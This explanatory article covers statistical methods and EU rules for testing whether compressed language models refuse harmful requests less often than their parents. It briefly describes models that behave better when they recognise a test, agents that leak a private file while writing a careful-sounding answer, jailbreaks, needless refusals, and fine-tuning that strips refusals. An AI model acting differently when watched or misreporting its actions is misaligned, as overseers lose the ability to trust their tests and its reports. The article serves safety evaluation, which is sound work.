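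Many services add a filter that blocks harmful answers, and this can hide a change in the model itself. Suppose the parent complies with 2% of harmful requests, the child complies with 5%, and the filter catches 90% of the harmful answers. Users would receive harmful answers to 0.2% of such requests from the parent and 0.5% from the child. In a test of 400 prompts, that is about one harmful answer from the parent and two from the child, too few to reveal the difference. Testers therefore need results both with and without the filter. If the weights are public, the result without the filter or system prompt matters most, because anyone who downloads the model can leave them out.

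Random sampling of tokens also causes some flips. Running the parent twice on the same prompts shows how many to expect from sampling alone.

### One test at each stage

Li and colleagues, who counted flips after quantization in models for small devices, recommend testing security after every change to the model and then accepting, adjusting or reverting the change. For a compressed model, that means running the same prompts after compression, after recovery training, after alignment and after any final quantization. The table gives invented results for one such series of tests.

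| Version | Harmful requests it complies with | Change from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 2.0% | |
| Child after pruning | 7.0% | +5.0 |
| Child after recovery training | 3.0% | −4.0 |
| Child after helpfulness alignment | 6.0% | +3.0 |
| Child after 4-bit quantization | 6.5% | +0.5 |
| Parent after the same alignment | 5.0% | +3.0 (from the original parent) |

Testing only the first and last versions of this model would show a rise of 4.5 points but not its cause. Testing every version shows that recovery training repaired most of the damage from pruning and that alignment then weakened refusals again. The same alignment weakened the parent's refusals just as much, so the developer should change the alignment data, perhaps by adding refusals, before doing more distillation.

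Just after pruning, testers should also record how many answers are coherent, because a grader may count nonsense as safe.

The right baseline depends on which model the developer compressed. For an aligned Minitron model, it is the base parent after the same alignment.

Testing every stage takes little compute compared with distillation. A model version that answers 2,000 prompts with 500 tokens each generates one million tokens, whereas NVIDIA distilled gpt-oss-puzzle-88B on 84 billion tokens.

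### What the prompts should cover

| Area | What to send | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Plain requests from many categories of harm | Useful help with the harm |
| Adversarial prompts | Known jailbreaks, and new attacks developed against the child | The same |
| Needless refusals | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | A refusal |
| Bias | Questions about people that the context does not answer | A stereotyped answer |
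| Truthfulness | Common falsehoods, and questions the model probably can't answer | A confident false answer |
| Languages | The harmful and harmless requests in every language users write | As in English |
| Long conversations | Requests that become harmful over several turns or follow a long document | Help at any turn |
| Tool use | Tasks in which a forbidden action is available | Taking the action |

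A fair test of resistance to jailbreaks requires attacking the parent and the compressed model separately, with the same effort. Attackers often find a jailbreak by adjusting a prompt until it works on one particular model. A prompt developed on the parent may fail on the compressed model simply because the weights have changed, making the compressed model look more robust than it is.

Testing other languages is worthwhile because compression can lower performance in them while English scores hold steady. Von Rad and colleagues found that 4-bit GPTQ left Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score practically unchanged (61.38 before and 61.36 after) but lowered its average on a similar test in 14 languages from 56.0 to 49.3. These scores measure knowledge, so they don't show that refusals weaken in the same way. Kadadekar's safety tests include no non-English prompts or multi-turn attacks, so the effect of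 quantization on refusals in those settings is still largely unknown.

In tool-use tests, the grader should check what the model did, because a model can send a file it should have kept private and then write an answer that sounds careful. The eight areas also need separate scores, because in an average, answering more harmless questions can offset lost refusals, as happened with UniComp's combined safety score.

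Kadadekar also proposes a quick screen, the Refusal Template Stability Index, to decide which quantized versions most need a full test. A well-aligned model tends to open its refusals with the same few phrases. The index measures how much those openings have changed, using four features, including the number of different openings and the length of the refusals. It flagged all ten versions that had lost many refusals but little or no quality, and rated 23 of the other 35 as low-risk.

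This is less impressive than it sounds because Kadadekar chose the features and thresholds on the same 45 versions. Counting different openings alone would have flagged nine of the ten. The index also requires the model's answers to harmful requests, and a tester who has those could grade them directly instead.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a tester sends 400 harmful prompts to both models. The parent complies with 8 and the child with 20:

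| | Child refuses | Child complies |
|---|---|---|
| Parent refuses | 376 | 16 |
| Parent complies | 4 | 4 |

The 380 prompts on which the models agree add nothing to the difference between them. Let b be the number of flips to unsafe, c the number of flips to safe, and n the number of prompts. The rise in the attack success rate is

d = (b − c)/n = (16 − 4)/400 = 3 points

To find the standard error, give each prompt a value of 1 if it flipped to unsafe, −1 if it flipped to safe and 0 if it did not flip. The standard error of the average value is

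SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(20 − 0.36) / 400 = 1.11 points

The 95% interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 1.11, or about 0.8 to 5.2 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would widen it to between 0.5 and 5.5.

The exact McNemar test asks how likely such an uneven split would be if compression favoured neither direction. Each of the 20 flips would then be like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 16 or more flips to unsafe is

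(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 = 0.0059

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to choose 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 flips out of 20. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.012. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the child probably does comply more often than its parent.

That conclusion is weaker if the tester made many comparisons and picked this one. Twenty comparisons of equally safe models would produce about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. A simple correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. For twenty comparisons, the threshold becomes 0.0025, and the p-value of 0.012 would not pass it. Testers should therefore choose the main comparison before they see any results.

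The same test shows no statistically significant net loss of refusals in any of the 24 compressed models that Li and colleagues studied. They made four versions of each of six models, two by quantization and two by removing 10% or 20% of the weights, and compared them with the parents on 100 harmful prompts. The largest net loss was in Qwen2.5-7B with 20% of its weights removed, which lost seven refusals and gained two (p = 0.18). The only two significant changes were gains in refusals by the quantized versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The study is too small to establish a general loss of refusals or to show that the models stayed safe.

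### Checking the grader against people

The worked comparison depends on 20 flips among 800 answers, so even a fairly accurate grader could distort the result. Von Rad and colleagues checked their two automatic graders against human labels on 200 answers. GPT-4o matched the human labels on 97% of them, and a smaller classifier matched on 91%. A grader with 97% accuracy would mislabel about 24 of the 800 answers, which is more than the 20 flips.

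Raw agreement can also flatter a grader when nearly all the answers are refusals. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If people label 95% of answers as refusals, a grader that calls everything a refusal agrees with them 95% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is also 95%, so its kappa is zero. In von Rad and colleagues' check, kappa was 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for the smaller classifier.

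Each type of prompt needs its own check. In Kadadekar's study, two model judges agreed on 98% of the bias answers and 91% of the answers to plain harmful requests, but on only 86% of the jailbreak answers and 74% of the truthfulness answers. They disagreed mainly about answers that combined harmful content with a disclaimer, so testers should decide in advance how to classify these. Keyword matching is even riskier. For one 4-bit version of Mistral-7B, the refusal rate from keyword matching differed from the judge's by 65 percentage points.

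People can read both answers to each of the 20 prompts that flipped, without knowing which model wrote which, and then a random sample of the rest to look for failures that the grader missed in both models. A few hours of reading could change the conclusion. If they decide that 5 of the 16 flips to unsafe were grading mistakes, the split becomes 11 against 4, the rise falls to 1.75 points and the p-value increases to 0.12.

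### Setting a tolerance

A developer may accept a slightly less safe model if it is much cheaper to run. Suppose the developer decides before the test to tolerate a rise of up to 2 points. The child then passes only if the whole 95% interval lies below 2, so that a larger rise is unlikely. In the worked comparison, the best estimate is 3 points and the child fails because the interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2. The true rise could still be below 2 points, but the developer has to show that the child is safe enough.

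A compressed model should not pass just because a test finds no significant difference from its parent. In Li and colleagues' test, the 4-bit version of Gemma-2-2B stopped refusing four prompts and started refusing one. That is also a rise of 3 points, but with only 100 prompts the interval runs from −1.3 to 7.3 and the p-value is 0.38. If a p-value above 0.05 counted as a pass, Gemma would pass and the child in the worked comparison would fail, although both show the same rise. That rule would reward developers for running small tests, whereas a tolerance rewards larger tests because more prompts narrow the interval.

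If compression really has no net effect, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

n = f × (1.96 + 0.84)² / m²

where f is the share of prompts that flip in either direction and m is the tolerance. With 5% of prompts flipping and a tolerance of 2 points, n is 980. With 21% flipping, as in the 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B, it is about 4,100. The number depends heavily on f, so a small pilot test helps to choose the size of the main one.

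The size of the tolerance is a judgement about harm and can't be derived from statistics. If the parent complies with 2% of harmful requests, a 2-point rise doubles the number of harmful answers. Kadadekar's 10-point cutoff for a hidden danger is reasonable for picking out dramatic failures but much too lenient for approving a model. A developer could allow 2 points for minor harms and far less for help with weapons. A compressed model that matches an unsafe parent is still unsafe, so there should also be an absolute limit on the rate of harmful answers.

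### Zero failures and rare behaviour

A perfect score has an upper limit too. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent prompts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass a 300-prompt test about once in twenty tries. If a model has zero failures in n prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1%. A 1% failure rate matters for a public service because someone who sends 100 different harmful requests would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

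Some failures are too rare for ordinary tests to catch reliably. A test of 300 prompts has a 97% chance of missing a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 requests. These calculations also assume that the test prompts resemble what users will send. If a failure occurs only with an unusual phrase or in a language the test omits, more prompts of the same type won't reveal it. Developers can look for such cases by attacking the model and by monitoring it after release.

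### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and compression could change how often it does. Suppose both parent and child comply with 1% of harmful requests when they recognise a test and with 10% when they don't. If the parent recognises 90% of the test prompts, it complies with 1.9% of them. If the child recognises only half, it complies with 5.5%. The child looks much worse, although the two models would behave identically with real users. Conversely, a child that has become less safe in ordinary use can look safer than its parent if it recognises more of the tests.

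Realistic prompts help, as does checking how often each model mentions being tested in its reasoning. However, a model may recognise a test without saying so, and a small compressed model may write down less of its reasoning, so these checks can't rule out a problem even if they find none.

### Dangerous abilities after further tuning

If pruning lowers a model's score on questions about dangerous subjects, the model is not necessarily safer. It may simply have become worse at answering questions in general, and further tuning may bring much of the lost ability back.

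For a model with public weights, testers should tune copies of both the compressed model and its parent on the same modest amount of relevant data, because tuning the compressed model alone can't show whether compression removed anything. The result only shows what that much tuning can bring out, and someone with more data, better methods or a stronger teacher model may bring out more.

### How the EU Code treats a model as safe as its reference

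The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it presumes when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers can meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, include much of the procedure above. Companies that sign must test their safeguards against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and try to bring out hidden abilities at least as skillfully as likely misusers would. They report the results to the European AI Office, along with the system prompt, the differences between versions of the model, and at least five random examples from each relevant test.

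A signatory can skip some of this work for a "similarly safe or safer" model. It first needs a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions:

- The model has completed the full risk assessment, or was on the market before the Code's publication.
- The signatory knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

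The new model then has to satisfy three more:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference on short tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to expect such a rise.

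A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluators before release, and the signatory doesn't have to give independent researchers free access to it afterwards. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little extra to do for the two smaller models.

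This makes sense when the main danger is what a model can do, since a smaller model usually can do less, but it fits compression less well. The numerical condition covers only capabilities, and most compressed models pass it easily because they score slightly below their parents. A child that has lost a third of its refusals would pass too. Only the last condition covers refusals, and it depends on known differences or ones the signatory has reasonable grounds to expect, so a signatory that never tested the child's refusals would know of no difference.

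But enough studies have now found weaker refusals after pruning or quantization that a signatory arguably does have reasonable grounds to expect a change. The Code also requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, though it sets no figure for that margin and doesn't explicitly require a paired test of refusals. The AI Office could ask for such a test whenever the new model is a compressed version of the reference model.

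The rules for updates are stricter in one respect. If further training materially changes a model's abilities or tendencies and undermines the case for its safety, the signatory has to reassess the risks, and if the change is deliberate, it must finish before releasing the changed model. The Code gives further post-training as an example and doesn't mention compression there, but a large enough change from compression would also require reassessment.

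Few companies have to consider any of this. The experts who led the drafting assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the European Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

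### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many compressed models are made by companies that didn't train the parent. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company counts as the provider of a new model only in exceptional cases. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. Even then, the company only has to document its own changes and new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

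Nemotron-49B falls far below the rule's threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. That gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the 70-billion-parameter parent, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The child's 55 billion tokens of distillation and long-context training took about 1.6 × 10²² operations, or 0.3% of the parent's total. Its 25 million alignment tokens add about a millionth of that total. NVIDIA would have had to train the child on roughly 7 trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold.

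The larger Llama-Nemotron Ultra matters more because its 405-billion-parameter parent took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train by the same estimate, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. Distillation and extra pretraining for the 253-billion-parameter child took about 0.6% of that compute. Ultra's later reasoning training used more, but nothing published suggests that it came near a third of the parent's compute.

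The rule spares small developers a great deal of paperwork, and most fine-tuning probably doesn't need a regulator's attention. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes safety. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training on ten harmful examples removed most refusals and used a tiny fraction of the computing power of the original training. Under the rule, a company that made such a change would not become a provider. It may still have other duties under the Act if it uses the model in a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants.

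The rules are also changing. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and that the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment start on 2 December 2027. Its summary of the 2026 guidelines on general-purpose models doesn't mention the one-third rule, so a company that relies on that rule should check the current text.

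### What model cards disclose

The public documents for compressed models released in 2026 contain little evidence on refusals:

| Model | Safety information |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-puzzle-88B | The main card lists eight capability benchmarks and refers to a separate safety subcard |
| HyperNova-60B, February and May versions | No safety benchmark, and a warning that compression may affect some behaviours |
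| Puzzle-75B | 23 benchmarks in the technical report, none of which tests refusals |
| Bolt | A rate for avoiding false answers, but no refusal test among the main results |

Readers can tell that Bolt became worse at avoiding false answers than its parent only because NVIDIA published the same measure for both models. For refusals, none of these documents gives attack success rates for both a parent and its compressed model. The developers may have run such tests privately, but an operator who downloads the weights can't rely on unpublished results.

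The Code is unlikely to change this for compressed models. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office, not to the public. They publish summaries where these are needed to reduce risks, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they don't have to do so for models that qualify as similarly safe or safer.

A useful disclosure would be short. For the worked comparison, the card could state that the parent complied with 8 of 400 harmful prompts and the child with 20, and that 16 answers flipped to unsafe and 4 to safe. It would also need to name the prompt set, the grader, the precision, the serving software and the system prompt. An operator could then calculate the interval, apply a different tolerance and repeat the test on the downloaded file.
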